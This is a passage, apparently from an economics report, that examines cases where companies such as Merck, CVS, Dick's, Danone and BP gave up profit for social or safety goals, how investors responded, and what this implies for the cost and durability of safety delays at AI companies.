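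Johnson & Johnson also brought the capsules back, announcing their return in tamper-resistant packaging in November 1982. An Extra-Strength capsule sold for about a penny more than a tablet, and a Merrill Lynch analyst told Moore that capsules had greatly helped revenue. The company gave them up only after a second poisoning in 1986, when its shares fell $5.50 in a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*.

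Burke took charge of the crisis himself. He said it had been hard to convince the managers of the Tylenol subsidiary that headquarters didn't care what a solution cost, and he thought the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company. No single owner controlled Johnson & Johnson's votes. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, created by the company's former chairman, was the largest shareholder in the early 1970s, with about 21 percent of the shares, according to its *Our History*. A 1969 tax law forced it to reduce that stake.

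### Merck gives away a drug

River blindness is a parasitic disease that afflicts some of the poorest people in Africa. In 1978, while Merck was developing ivermectin to treat parasites in animals, one of its scientists suggested that the drug might also work against river blindness. Human trials began in Dakar in 1981. In October 1987 Merck's chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that the company would donate the drug, under the name Mectizan, in as large a quantity as people needed and for as long as they needed it.

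Neither the patients nor their governments could afford the drug, so Merck did not turn down paying customers. Vagelos first asked the World Health Organization to fund it. Edmans, in *Grow the Pie*, puts the cost at $2 million to set up a distribution channel and $20 million a year to produce the drug. Merck had sales of about $5 billion and a profit of about $900 million in 1987, so the yearly cost, before any tax relief, was about 0.4 percent of sales and 2 percent of profit.

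If the cost had stayed at $20 million a year forever, its present value would have been $200 million at a required return of 10 percent, or roughly 1 percent of Merck's value at the time. But the promise had no upper limit, and the programme grew. Merck (2025) counted five billion donated treatments over 38 years and extended part of the donation through 2030. The owners gave up what it cost to make and deliver the tablets. Valuing the treatments at a commercial price would exaggerate the sacrifice, because nobody was going to pay that price.

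The share price is no help in judging how investors felt, because Vagelos made the announcement on October 21, 1987, two days after the worst one-day crash in American stock market history. Merck's shares were widely held, and its shareholders never forced the company to stop.

The title of Collins's (2004) history of the programme, *Profitable gifts*, hints at the selfish explanation. The animal drug had already paid for much of the research, and for a small yearly sum Merck earned the gratitude of governments and health agencies and became a more attractive employer for scientists. These benefits were far less certain than the cost, and it would be hard to show that they were worth $20 million a year.

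Merck's programme had more influence than Vagelos suggested when he told Penn Today that he knew of no other drug company that had tried to do the same. In 1998 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, promised to donate albendazole until the world had eliminated lymphatic filariasis. Doctors in much of Africa treat the disease with albendazole and Merck's ivermectin together.

### Google stops censoring its Chinese search engine

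Google opened a search engine in China in 2006 and removed results that the government objected to. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It said it was no longer willing to censor results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the authorities could block or filter for users on the mainland.

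Analysts put Google's yearly revenue in China at roughly $300 million to $600 million, or 1 to 3 percent of its total of about $24 billion. Google called the amount immaterial. The future business was worth more. Google had about a third of the Chinese search market, and its rival Baidu had nearly 60 percent. Baidu's revenue rose from about $650 million in 2009 to $5.3 billion in 2013. If Google had kept its position relative to Baidu, its revenue in China might have reached about $3 billion in 2013, or 5 percent of its total revenue that year.

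That calculation uses hindsight and assumes that the government would have let Google prosper. Investors' reaction in January 2010 is a better guide to the decision's expected cost. On the day after the announcement, Google's shares fell by less than 1 percent and Baidu's rose by about 14 percent. Baidu was then worth about $13 billion, so investors thought it had gained about $1.8 billion. If Google lost the same amount, it gave up about 1 percent of its value.

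Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, together held about two thirds of the votes. Other shareholders could sell their shares but could not outvote them.

Google also had selfish reasons to pull its search engine out of China. It was losing to Baidu, it had just suffered a serious hack, and its reputation for protecting users' data mattered in every other country. Its withdrawal was only partial, since it kept engineers and sales staff in China and went on selling advertisements to Chinese companies seeking customers abroad. By 2018 some of its employees were building a new censored search engine, called Dragonfly. Many of their colleagues protested after the press reported it, and in 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

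### CVS stops selling cigarettes

In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced it would stop selling tobacco in its 7,600 stores. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said tobacco had no place where people came for health care. CVS expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales of tobacco and other things smokers bought on the same visit, or 1.6 percent of its $127 billion revenue.

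The loss was a larger share of profit than of revenue, because much of CVS's revenue came from processing prescriptions at thin margins. The company estimated the loss at 17 cents a share each year, or about 4 percent of earnings. At a required return of 10 percent, a permanent loss of that size is worth $1.70 a share, or 2.6 percent of the share price of about $66.

CVS shares fell only about 1 percent on the day of the announcement, in which the company also told investors that it had found other opportunities that should offset the lost tobacco profit. It wanted to run more clinics, work with hospitals, and manage drug benefits for employers and insurers, and cigarettes were an awkward product for a company selling health care. Later in 2014 it began to offer a drug plan that could charge patients up to $15 more to fill a prescription at a pharmacy that sold tobacco. Some cities, including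 San Francisco and Boston, had already banned pharmacies from selling tobacco.

CVS's shares had risen by more than 40 percent by the end of the year, but this does not prove that the decision paid off, although many people took it that way. The shares of large companies often move that much for other reasons, and CVS's drug-benefit business was growing quickly. The decision did reduce sales in the front of its shops in 2015.

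Many institutions held shares in CVS, and none had control. The company has kept its policy of not selling cigarettes, but its largest competitor, Walgreens, went on selling them. CVS's own researchers reported that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than others to stop buying them, although most smokers could go to another shop.

### Dick's Sporting Goods stops selling assault-style rifles

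On February 14, 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Edward Stack, chief executive of the sports retailer Dick's and son of its founder, learned that the killer had once bought a shotgun from the company, though he had not used it in the attack. Two weeks later Stack announced that Dick's would stop selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines, and would no longer sell any gun to anyone under 21.

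The rifles were a small part of Dick's business. Its main stores had stopped selling them after another school massacre in 2012, and only its 35 Field & Stream hunting stores still did. Most of the loss came from the reaction, as many hunters stayed away and some gun makers refused to supply the company. Stack first put the lost sales at about $150 million and later at about $250 million, or 2 to 3 percent of revenue of $8.4 billion.

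The company kept about 29 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. At that margin, the lost sales would have earned it $44 million to $73 million, or 10 to 16 percent of its operating profit in 2018. The upper figure is probably too high, because guns tend to carry lower margins than clothes and shoes, and fewer sales need fewer staff. Stack also had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large in public. Even so, none of the other five companies gave up as large a share of its existing profit.

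The shares barely moved on the day of the announcement. They rose about 25% at the end of May, when Dick's reported better profits than investors had expected. Stack held a majority of the votes, so nobody could have removed him for the decision, and he bore more of the loss than any other shareholder.

The selfish explanation is weaker for Dick's than for Tylenol or CVS, because Stack had expected to lose money. Hunting was already a declining business, and when Dick's removed hunting products from ten stores as a test, the space earned more with other goods. Dick's then removed them from hundreds of stores. But it ran the test months after the announcement.

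### AstraZeneca sells a vaccine at cost

In April 2020 AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company with little experience of vaccines, agreed to make and distribute the Covid-19 vaccine that scientists at the University of Oxford were developing. It promised to make no profit from the vaccine during the pandemic, and never to profit from sales to poor countries. The European Union paid less than €2 a dose, compared with at least €12 for the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

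AstraZeneca took in $4 billion from the vaccine in 2021, 11 percent of its $37 billion revenue. To earn a 25 percent profit margin, a little less than Pfizer reported on its own vaccine, AstraZeneca would have had to charge about $5.3 billion for the same doses. Its profit on the vaccine would then have been $1.3 billion, equal to 3.6 percent of its 2021 revenue and 13 percent of its core operating profit, which excludes unusual items.

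But AstraZeneca may never have had the chance to earn that money. Oxford wanted the vaccine to be cheap and widely available, and would probably have looked for another partner if the company had insisted on a profit. In that case AstraZeneca would have had no vaccine at all. Compared with that, the promise cost shareholders little, since governments paid for much of the development and ordered doses in advance. In the first quarter of 2021 the vaccine lowered earnings by three cents a share.

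AstraZeneca's directors made the agreement, and large institutions held most of the shares. The company announced the deal a day after its quarterly results, in the middle of a pandemic, so nobody can separate its effect on the share price from everything else that week. In return for its promise, AstraZeneca gained the goodwill of governments that buy its other drugs and the option to make money later. It used that option in November 2021, when it began signing new contracts with richer countries at a modest profit. By 2024 demand had moved to newer vaccines, and AstraZeneca withdrew its own from the European market.

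### The six cases side by side

| Company | What it gave up | Cost to owners | Who held the votes | Share price | Did it last? | Best selfish explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Every Tylenol capsule on sale | $50 million after tax; 0.6 percent of the company's value | Dispersed owners; a foundation was a large holder | Fell 15 percent in days, mostly because of the poisonings | Capsules returned within months; ended in 1986 | Saved a brand worth over $1 billion |
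| Merck, 1987 | Cost of making a drug for free | About $20 million a year at first; 2 percent of profit | Dispersed owners | Unreadable, two days after a crash | Yes, and it grew | Reputation and recruitment |
| Google, 2010 | Censored search in China | 1 to 3 percent of revenue, plus future growth | Founders and chief executive, about two thirds | Fell less than 1 percent | Yes, though staff worked on a new version | Security, and a losing position against Baidu |
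| CVS, 2014 | Tobacco sales | $2 billion of revenue a year; 4 percent of profit | Dispersed owners | Fell about 1 percent | Yes | Helped it sell health care |
| Dick's, 2018 | Assault-style rifles and some other gun sales | $150 million to $250 million of sales; 10 to 16 percent of a year's operating profit | Stack, a majority | Barely moved | Yes, and it went further | Freed space for better-selling goods |
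| AstraZeneca, 2020–21 | Profit on a Covid vaccine | Up to $1.3 billion in 2021; 13 percent of core operating profit | Dispersed owners | Unreadable | Until late 2021, longer for poor countries | Oxford's terms, public funding and later profits |

### Which of them were real sacrifices?

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (2008), the economists Forest Reinhardt, Robert Stavins and Richard Vietor ask whether the law allows firms to sacrifice profit for the public good, whether firms can do so and survive competition, whether they should given what society gains, and whether they actually do. They wrote about the environment, but the questions apply equally well to these cases.

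The law was not an obstacle in any of the six cases. Google, CVS and Dick's were Delaware companies, and each could name a business reason, which is enough under the business judgment rule. Reinhardt and his co-authors conclude that American courts give managers a lot of discretion.

In a fiercely competitive market, a firm whose sacrifice raises its costs loses customers to its rivals, or investors to more profitable firms. Reinhardt and his co-authors expect sacrifices to last only where something protects the firm, such as market power, or customers, staff or shareholders willing to bear the cost. Google earned huge profits from search outside China. Merck had a patent and many other drugs to sell, and Burke said that Johnson & Johnson's size had made the recall easier. CVS and Dick's faced more competition, but the product each gave up was a small part of its sales.

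Their third question is whether society gains more than the owners lose, and the cases differ most on this point. Merck's donation is the clearest success. It cost $20 million a year, which would have been worthwhile even if it had saved the sight of only a few thousand people annually, and it reached many millions. A smoker turned away by CVS could go to Walgreens, and a rifle buyer could find another gun shop, so most of the sales those companies lost went to other sellers. Chinese users moved from Google to Baidu, which was also censored, so their access to information improved little, although Google stopped taking part in the censorship.

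Reinhardt and his co-authors found little solid evidence of companies deliberately sacrificing profit, and the six cases add little more. The Tylenol recall almost certainly raised the company's expected value, so it doesn't count as a sacrifice. Burke may well have been willing to lose money, but the figures suggest he didn't have to. CVS probably took a small loss for its shareholders in return for a better position in health care, but it told them it would earn the money back, so this could have been an ordinary business decision.

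Merck passes the test, because on any plausible estimate it could have earned the same goodwill for less money than an unlimited promise to give its drug away. Its case is also closer to philanthropy than the others, although shareholders could not have given the drug away themselves while Merck held the patent. Google probably passes, because a purely financial owner might have moved the servers and tightened security but kept the search engine as an inexpensive bet on China's growth. AstraZeneca passes only if it could have obtained the vaccine on commercial terms.

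Of the six firms, Dick's has the strongest claim to have given up profitable business. When Stack made the choice, he expected to lose sales and had no obvious way to get them back, and he did lose them. The sacrifice was also the largest relative to the firm's size, at up to 3 percent of revenue and 16 percent of one year's operating profit. If that profit had been lost permanently, the company would have lost about a sixth of its value. The share price held steady, which suggests that investors didn't expect a permanent loss of that size, and Dick's did fill the shelves with other goods.

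The mildest 90-day delay considered earlier would cost a $1 trillion AI company 2.3 percent of its value, slightly less than CVS's owners would have lost if nothing had replaced the tobacco profits. The most expensive version would cost 9.1 percent, and none of the six companies' share prices clearly fell by that much because of the company's own decision.

Google and Dick's, the two companies where insiders controlled the votes, also made two of the more convincing sacrifices. This doesn't follow from the voting rule alone, since under that rule a large owner needs more altruism than a small one to vote for a loss. But a controlling owner sees the decision as his own and can't leave the responsibility to other voters. Two cases are very weak evidence, and many controlling owners have used the same control to do harm.

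### Why these are the cases people know

Business schools and newspapers chose these six cases selectively. Penn Today notes that a business-ethics course at the Wharton School uses the Merck donation as a case study, and the Los Angeles Times called Tylenol the textbook example of crisis management. A teacher who wants to show that doing good is profitable will pick a company that did good and then prospered. Far fewer people would be studying the Tylenol recall if the product had disappeared from shops in 1983.

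Luck alone would produce many such examples. Suppose 200 companies each adopt a policy that costs their owners 2 percent of the company's value. Over the next year, each share price also moves relative to the market for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. About 94 of the companies will beat the market, and about 20 will beat it by at least 30 points, as CVS did in 2014. Someone who looked only at those 20 could conclude that the policies were profitable, even though all 200 lost money.

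Poisonings of other painkillers provide a small check on this problem. Mitchell also studied later tampering cases and found significant stock-market losses only in the 1986 case, which again involved Tylenol. The other brands had much less to lose, so the famous Tylenol case was unusual from the start. Dowdell and colleagues add that the best-known consequence, tamper-resistant packaging, was expensive for shareholders of companies that weren't involved. Shares of 28 other drug companies fell by an average of $310 million per company while regulators were working out the new packaging rules.

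Lists of firms that gave up profit also tend to leave out the failures. A firm that gives up too much may go bankrupt or replace its chief executive before anyone writes it up as a model. Investors pushed back against costly commitments at the food company Danone and the oil company BP, and neither is now a favourite example of responsible business. Other famous cases did not involve lost business. DuPont had substitutes to sell when it gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the family that owned the clothing maker Patagonia gave away its claim to the profits without closing any profitable line.

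The known cases are also skewed toward small losses. Most involve only 1 or 2 percent of revenue, because managers can give up that much without asking anyone. These cases show that shareholders will tolerate a small loss, especially when it comes with good publicity. They provide almost no evidence of how shareholders would react to a loss of 20 percent, because hardly any manager of a large listed company has tried to impose one.

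The list may also leave out some of the most genuine sacrifices, because outsiders rarely hear about products that a company decided not to launch. A company that expects praise for giving something up will announce it, and the praise helps make the decision profitable. Directors who turn down a lucrative but harmful project have less reason to publicize it, and Delaware law gives them a reason to describe the decision as prudent.

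## When did investors punish or reverse a sacrifice?

Shareholders tolerated the sacrifices by Merck and CVS, which were small and came when the companies were otherwise doing well. By contrast, Facebook, Danone and BP each told investors that it would put something ahead of short-term profit, and then disappointed them. Facebook's shares fell sharply but it kept its policy, Danone's chief executive lost his job, and BP abandoned its plan.

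### Facebook's worst day

In November 2017, after lawmakers had questioned Facebook about Russian propaganda on its site, Mark Zuckerberg warned investors that spending on security would reduce profits. "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits," he said in a results statement (Facebook, 2017). The shares fell 2.1 percent in after-hours trading (Vanian, 2017).

The news was much worse on July 25, 2018, when managers reported in Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018) that revenue had grown 42 percent in a year but costs had grown 50 percent. The finance chief, David Wehner, said revenue growth would slow sharply in each of the next two quarters. He also expected the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to fall from 44 percent to the mid-30s over several years. The next day the shares fell 19 percent, and the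 company lost $119 billion of its valuation. AP's *Facebook Stock Suffers Its Worst Day Ever* called this the largest one-day loss in market history.

Safety spending can explain only part of this. The shares had already dropped about 8 percent on the revenue figures before Wehner gave his forecasts, according to Stratechery's *Facebook Lenses*. Wehner blamed the slowdown on exchange rates, a new format called Stories that earned less from advertising, and new privacy choices for users. He listed safety and security among the reasons for rising costs, along with product development, data centres, virtual reality, marketing and content.

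An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Facebook shares plunge on growth fears* cut his estimate of Facebook's value by 6 percent, or about $12 a share, because of the forecast of lower margins. The shares fell $41, so by his estimate the forecast justified less than a third of the drop, and safety was only one reason margins were expected to fall.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reported more than $13 billion of spending on safety and security since 2016, or roughly $2.5 billion a year. If that cost continued forever, its present value at a required return of 10 percent would be $25 billion before tax, about a fifth of the $119 billion. Investors who expected the cost to grow with the company would have arrived at a higher figure. But investors had known about the spending for eight months, so the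 share price should already have reflected much of it.

The spending may also not have been a sacrifice. Stratechery argued that it would protect Facebook from competitors, because any new social network would have to spend similar sums from much smaller revenue.

The fall did not force Zuckerberg to do anything. He lost about $16 billion on paper in a day, but he controlled about 58 percent of the votes with only 13 percent of the economic interest, according to Trillium's *Facebook, Inc* (2020), a shareholder proposal for an independent chair. He had said on the call that he could offset the security costs by investing less in new products, but that he would not. By 2021 Facebook had 40,000 people working on safety and security. Its operating margin fell from 45 percent in 2018 to 34 percent in 2019, according to Facebook (2020), although it would have been about 41 percent without a $5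 billion privacy fine.

At the 2019 annual meeting, shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast 68 percent of their votes for an independent chair, by the count of the New York City Comptroller (2019), but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal. They weren't protesting against the safety budget. The comptroller, who had filed the proposal with other investors on behalf of the city's pension funds, called Facebook's responses to its problems "wholly inadequate". The same control that had protected the safety spending from investors who wanted higher profits also let Zuckerberg overrule investors who wanted him to be more careful.

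### Danone removes its chief executive

Danone, the French company that makes Activia yoghurt and Evian water, had no controlling owner. In June 2020 its shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies that write social and environmental goals into their articles of association. More than 99 percent were in favour, according to Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, said Danone had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman" (Cantale, 2021). He had lost both jobs less than nine months later.

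The vote did not ask shareholders to accept any particular loss. Like the Dutch pension savers, they approved a principle without a price.

In 2020, the pandemic closed restaurants and cut sales of bottled water. Danone's like-for-like sales fell by 1.5 percent that year, while Nestlé's grew by 3.6 percent and Unilever's by 1.9 percent. Danone's shares lost about 27 percent. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital Partners and Artisan Partners, called for a new chief executive, although together they owned less than 6 percent of the company, according to The Conversation.

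In early March 2021 the board offered a compromise in which Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. His critics replied that this left him too much power over his successor. Shareholders never had to vote on the matter, because the board removed him from both posts two weeks later. FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) reported the removal and the appointment of Gilles Schnepp, a director only since December, as chairman.

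Weak results probably explain most of this. The two firms complained about Danone's operations and its use of capital, and the Swiss bank Mirabaud also attributes Faber's departure to the results, as well as to a management style that had upset some directors. The investors left Danone's social commitments alone, which is more telling. At the next annual meeting, in April 2021, shareholders approved every resolution, and the committee that checks the company's progress towards its social goals carried on, according to Danone (2021). The company kept its new legal status under the next chief executive.

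Keeping the status cost very little, so its survival doesn't show that investors would have accepted expensive goals. According to The Conversation, Bluebell had also complained that Faber got the balance between sustainability and shareholders' returns wrong. Faber's public commitment to goals besides profit made it easy to blame those goals for the poor results.

It may also have attracted the activists. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (2020), by Mark DesJardine, Rodolphe Durand and Emilio Marti, examines 506 activist campaigns in the United States. According to a University of Montpellier teaching file that summarises the article, some investors see spending on sustainability as a warning that a company isn't trying hard enough to raise its share price.

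### BP goes back to oil

BP's plan was far more expensive than a change of legal status. In February 2020 its new chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to cut the company's net carbon emissions to zero by 2050. That August BP said it would cut oil and gas output by 40 percent between 2019 and 2030 and put much more money into renewable energy. At the 2022 annual meeting, shareholders cast 88 percent of votes in favor of its climate plan.

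Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine that year, which made a plan to produce less of both look costly. In February 2023 BP reduced the planned cut to 25 percent. Its shares rose about 8 percent that day, but BP also announced a record profit and a higher dividend then. Looney left in September over his personal relationships with colleagues, and the finance chief, Murray Auchincloss, replaced him.

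By early 2025 BP's shares were worth roughly what they had been when Looney announced his plan, while Exxon's had risen by well over half. BP's annual profit had dropped from $14 billion to $8.9 billion (Ambrose, 2025, *BP chief pledges 'reset' amid threat from activist investor*). The American hedge fund Elliott Investment Management had also bought a stake in BP. Hart Energy reported that BP's shares rallied at the news because investors expected Elliott to speed up changes and perhaps replace some directors.

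On February 26 Auchincloss dropped the cut in output altogether. BP would spend $10 billion a year on oil and gas and reduce its planned spending on renewables by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025). It now aimed to produce 2.3 million to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.36 million in 2024.

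The reversal didn't satisfy investors. The market's reaction was muted, and an analyst quoted by TerraDaily thought BP had turned back to oil too late. In April 2025 about a quarter of votes went against the chairman, Helge Lund, who had already said he would leave. In December BP announced that Meg O'Neill, who ran the Australian gas company Woodside, would replace Auchincloss. She started in April 2026, and a month later the board fired Lund's successor, Albert Manifold, who had pushed hard for cost cuts. Euronews' *British energy giant BP names Ian Tyler as chair after boardroom turmoil* (2026) reported the appointment of the next chairman in September.

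O'Neill has put BP's North Sea fields and its American biogas business up for sale, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). She will present her own strategy on December 15, 2026, and The Business Index's *BP’s Meg O’Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal* (2026) describes her choice as between buying back shares, producing more oil and gas, and keeping a larger financial cushion.

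BP's plan is a doubtful example of a profit sacrifice. Looney presented it as a way to make money in a world that would use less oil, so it was at least partly a business bet that failed. BP also abandoned the plan before carrying out most of it, since output in 2024 was only about 9 percent lower than in 2019. Some of BP's troubles were unrelated to climate, such as the charge of about $24 billion it took in 2022 when it gave up its stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft.

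### How activist investors reverse a policy

Danone and BP both did worse than their rivals for long enough that ordinary shareholders lost patience. In each case, an activist fund then bought a small stake and demanded changes. The directors saw that they might lose a shareholder vote, so they gave way without one.

Cantale calls activism a low-cost version of acquisition. In early 2025, buying BP would have cost more than £70 billion, but a 5 percent stake cost about £3.6 billion. In Britain, holders of 5 percent can make a company call a shareholder meeting, and a simple majority of the votes cast can remove a director. An activist fund still has to win over the pension funds and index funds that own most of the other shares. It has a much better chance if they have watched the company fall behind for years.

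A new chief executive can make the change more easily, because she has no past promises to defend and knows why her predecessor left. Amoral drift therefore doesn't require a takeover bid. Poison pills offer little protection against it, because they limit how many shares a fund can buy but can't stop other investors from voting with it.

Investors can also use the same method to push a company towards caution. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on Exxon's board while holding about 0.02 percent of the shares, after arguing that Exxon was unprepared for a move away from oil. Exxon, too, had performed poorly for years, and the fund told other investors that its proposals would make them richer.

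A campaign is worthwhile for the fund if it can recover enough value. Suppose a permanent safety policy lowers an AI company's valuation from $1 trillion to $909 billion, the same loss as in the most expensive version of the 90-day delay. A fund could buy 1 percent of the company for $9.1 billion and make about $900 million by getting the policy scrapped. It couldn't make that money from a single delay that had already ended, because there would be nothing left to reverse. Standing policies, such as a long testing period before every release, are therefore more exposed to activists than one-off decisions.

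A large AI company's size gives it some protection from activist investors. Five percent of a $1 trillion company costs $50 billion, more than almost any hedge fund could put into one investment. But Engine No. 1 showed that a fund with a tiny stake can win if big institutional investors agree with it.

### What a controlling owner changes

An activist can buy shares in a company like Facebook and complain in public, but can't outvote the controlling owner. That owner can ignore a low share price for as long as the company doesn't need to sell new shares and can keep employees whose pay includes stock.

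Zuckerberg may still choose to listen to investors. In 2022 shares in Meta, Facebook's parent, lost about two thirds of their value while he was spending heavily on virtual reality. The investor Altimeter Capital published a letter urging him to cut costs, and within weeks he announced 11,000 layoffs.

A controlling owner can also drop a costly policy himself. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and relaxed its rules on what people could post, though no activist investor had forced him to. A controlling owner may also care less about the mission than the managers do, as the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's complained of its parent, Unilever. Control therefore removes the pressure of a shareholder vote, but it makes the policy depend on what one person or company wants.

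### Were investors only punishing bad management?

A defender of shareholders could say that none of these cases shows that investors object to sacrificing profit. Facebook's growth was slowing, Danone was losing ground to Nestlé, and BP had misjudged the oil market. Investors would have been angry about these problems at a company with no social goals.

Events at BP since 2025 support this view. In June 2026, more than a year after the company had abandoned its green plan, investors were still pushing for change, according to The Irish Times' *BP investors push for change at ‘mismanaged kingdom’* (2026). This suggests that the plan was not their only complaint.

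I think the defence is mostly right about Danone and partly right about BP, but it should not reassure a company that wants to give up profit. Real sacrifice and bad management both lower profits. Investors who see only the results can't easily tell them apart, and managers who have failed have a strong incentive to call the failure a sacrifice.

A delay for safety could make investors more likely to turn against a company's managers even if no investor objected to caution itself. Suppose investors turn against the managers of any company whose shares trail its rivals' by 25 percentage points in a year, whatever the reason. If luck moves the shares relative to rivals with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example of 200 companies, an ordinary company has a 16 percent chance of falling that far behind. The mildest 90-day delay, which costs 2.3 percent of the company's value,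 raises the chance to 18 percent, and the most expensive, which costs 9.1 percent, raises it to 26 percent.

A company that is well ahead of its rivals can more easily give up 9 percent of its value, because it can still look successful afterward. The danger also shrinks if its rivals bear the same cost, because then no company falls behind.

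## When have owners given away their claim to the profits?

Danone's investors could remove Emmanuel Faber because they held the votes. A few founders have protected their companies from that kind of pressure by giving them to a foundation or trust. These founders and their heirs lost the right to all later dividends, but the companies can go on earning as much as before.

### A company without an owner

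A foundation is a legal body with assets and a stated purpose but no owners. Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations* lists Bosch, Rolex, Carlsberg, Ikea and the Indian conglomerate Tata among the companies that foundations ultimately own.

The founder writes the foundation's charter and usually picks its first board. Board members then typically choose their own successors, so neither the founder's heirs nor the company's other shareholders can vote them out. The board uses the foundation's votes to elect the company's directors. The foundation spends the dividends it receives on its stated purpose or puts them back into the business, and the people who run it can't keep them. In Denmark, where such foundations are common, the Danish Business Authority checks that boards follow their charters, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*.

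A raider can't buy the foundation, because it has no shares. He could offer to buy the foundation's stake in the company, but the charter may forbid a sale, and the board members would not receive the money themselves. The takeover bid that Hart and Zingales used to explain amoral drift fails when a foundation is in control, because it relies on each small shareholder being tempted to sell.

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. It may want to use the company's profits to pay for charity, or it may want to decide how the company behaves. A nonprofit that wants only the profits has little reason to let the company earn less.

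### Abbe and the Zeiss works

The physicist Ernst Abbe developed a theory of the microscope that helped make Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena, Germany, a world leader. Zeiss made him a partner. In 1889, the year after Zeiss died, Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, and in 1891 he gave it his shares in the optical works and in the glassmaker Schott. Zeiss's son Roderich gave up his share for compensation, and Abbe stayed on as a manager.

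Abbe's charter of 1896 gave the company's workers paid holidays and pensions, and limited a manager's pay to ten times the average worker's. Some of these rules must have cost the company money, but others may have paid for themselves. When the works cut the working day from nine hours to eight in 1900, Abbe found that the workers produced slightly more.

The foundation is still the only shareholder of both parent companies, although each has sold shares in a subsidiary to the public.

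### Novo Nordisk

A foundation shares ownership of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with investors. The company grew out of two rival insulin makers from the 1920s. Each came under a foundation, and the two foundations merged in 1989.

Each of the company's A shares carries ten votes and each B share carries one, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The foundation's holding company owns all the A shares, and the foundation's charter forbids it to sell them. The A shares make up 24 percent of the capital but 76 percent of the votes, so a raider who bought every B share would still be outvoted by about three to one.

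The foundation also owns some B shares, which bring its total to 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.3 percent of the votes. Novo Nordisk paid close to 52 billion kroner in dividends in 2025, according to its *Value creation*. The foundation therefore received about 14.6 billion kroner, or roughly $2 billion, and ordinary investors received the other 37 billion.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation spends much of its money on medical research. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its grants depend partly on how well its companies do, so it has a strong interest in their profits. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value, the foundation used its voting control to push for a new board. The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors left. A foundation can be as impatient with poor results as an activist fund.

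### Hershey's abandoned sale

Milton Hershey, the Pennsylvania chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909. They had no children, and Hershey later said he had decided to "make the orphan boys of the United States my heirs". In 1918, three years after Catherine died, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million.

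Klick and Sitkoff (2008) recount in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the gift made the company's managers more timid, because they worried that a bad year would hurt the school. When demand boomed after the Second World War, Hershey's successor rationed chocolate instead of building more factories.

By 2002 the trust owned about a third of the company and controlled 77 percent of the votes. More than half its wealth was in the company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had urged it to spread its risk. On July 25 news broke that the trustees wanted to sell, and the shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

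People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and marched against the sale. Fisher, who was running for governor, won a temporary injunction. On September 17 the trustees met for ten hours to consider an offer of $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. They rejected it by ten votes to seven, and the next day the shares closed at $65.

In an event study, Klick and Sitkoff found that news of the sale raised the share price by more than 25 percent and that the cancellation lowered it by almost 12 percent. They estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including $850 million for the trust. Fisher's campaign advertisements claimed that he had saved over 6,000 jobs, which would put the cost to shareholders at about $450,000 per job.

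I read the $2.7 billion as a lost windfall, because investors who had owned the shares before July ended up slightly better off than they started. The jump in price may have reflected the gains a new owner could make by running Hershey better, but Klick and Sitkoff accept that it could also have come from savings in a merger or from a buyer willing to overpay.

The trustees wanted the money for the school and gave it up only because a politician and an angry town stopped the sale. That November Pennsylvania changed its law to require trustees in their position to consider the local economy and notify the attorney general before selling control. Hershey also turned down a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez in 2016.

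### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, still owned it with his family in 2022. He had considered selling it and giving away the proceeds, but couldn't be sure a buyer would keep its values or its staff. He thought a stock market listing would be a disaster because of the pressure for short-term profit.

Instead the family gave away the whole company, which press reports valued at about $3 billion. They gave all the voting shares to a new trust, which has to keep the company to its environmental commitments, and all the other shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the profits on environmental causes. Eldar and Ørberg explain that the family separated the voting rights from the profits for tax reasons. Because Holdfast doesn't manage the company, it pays no income tax on the profits it receives.

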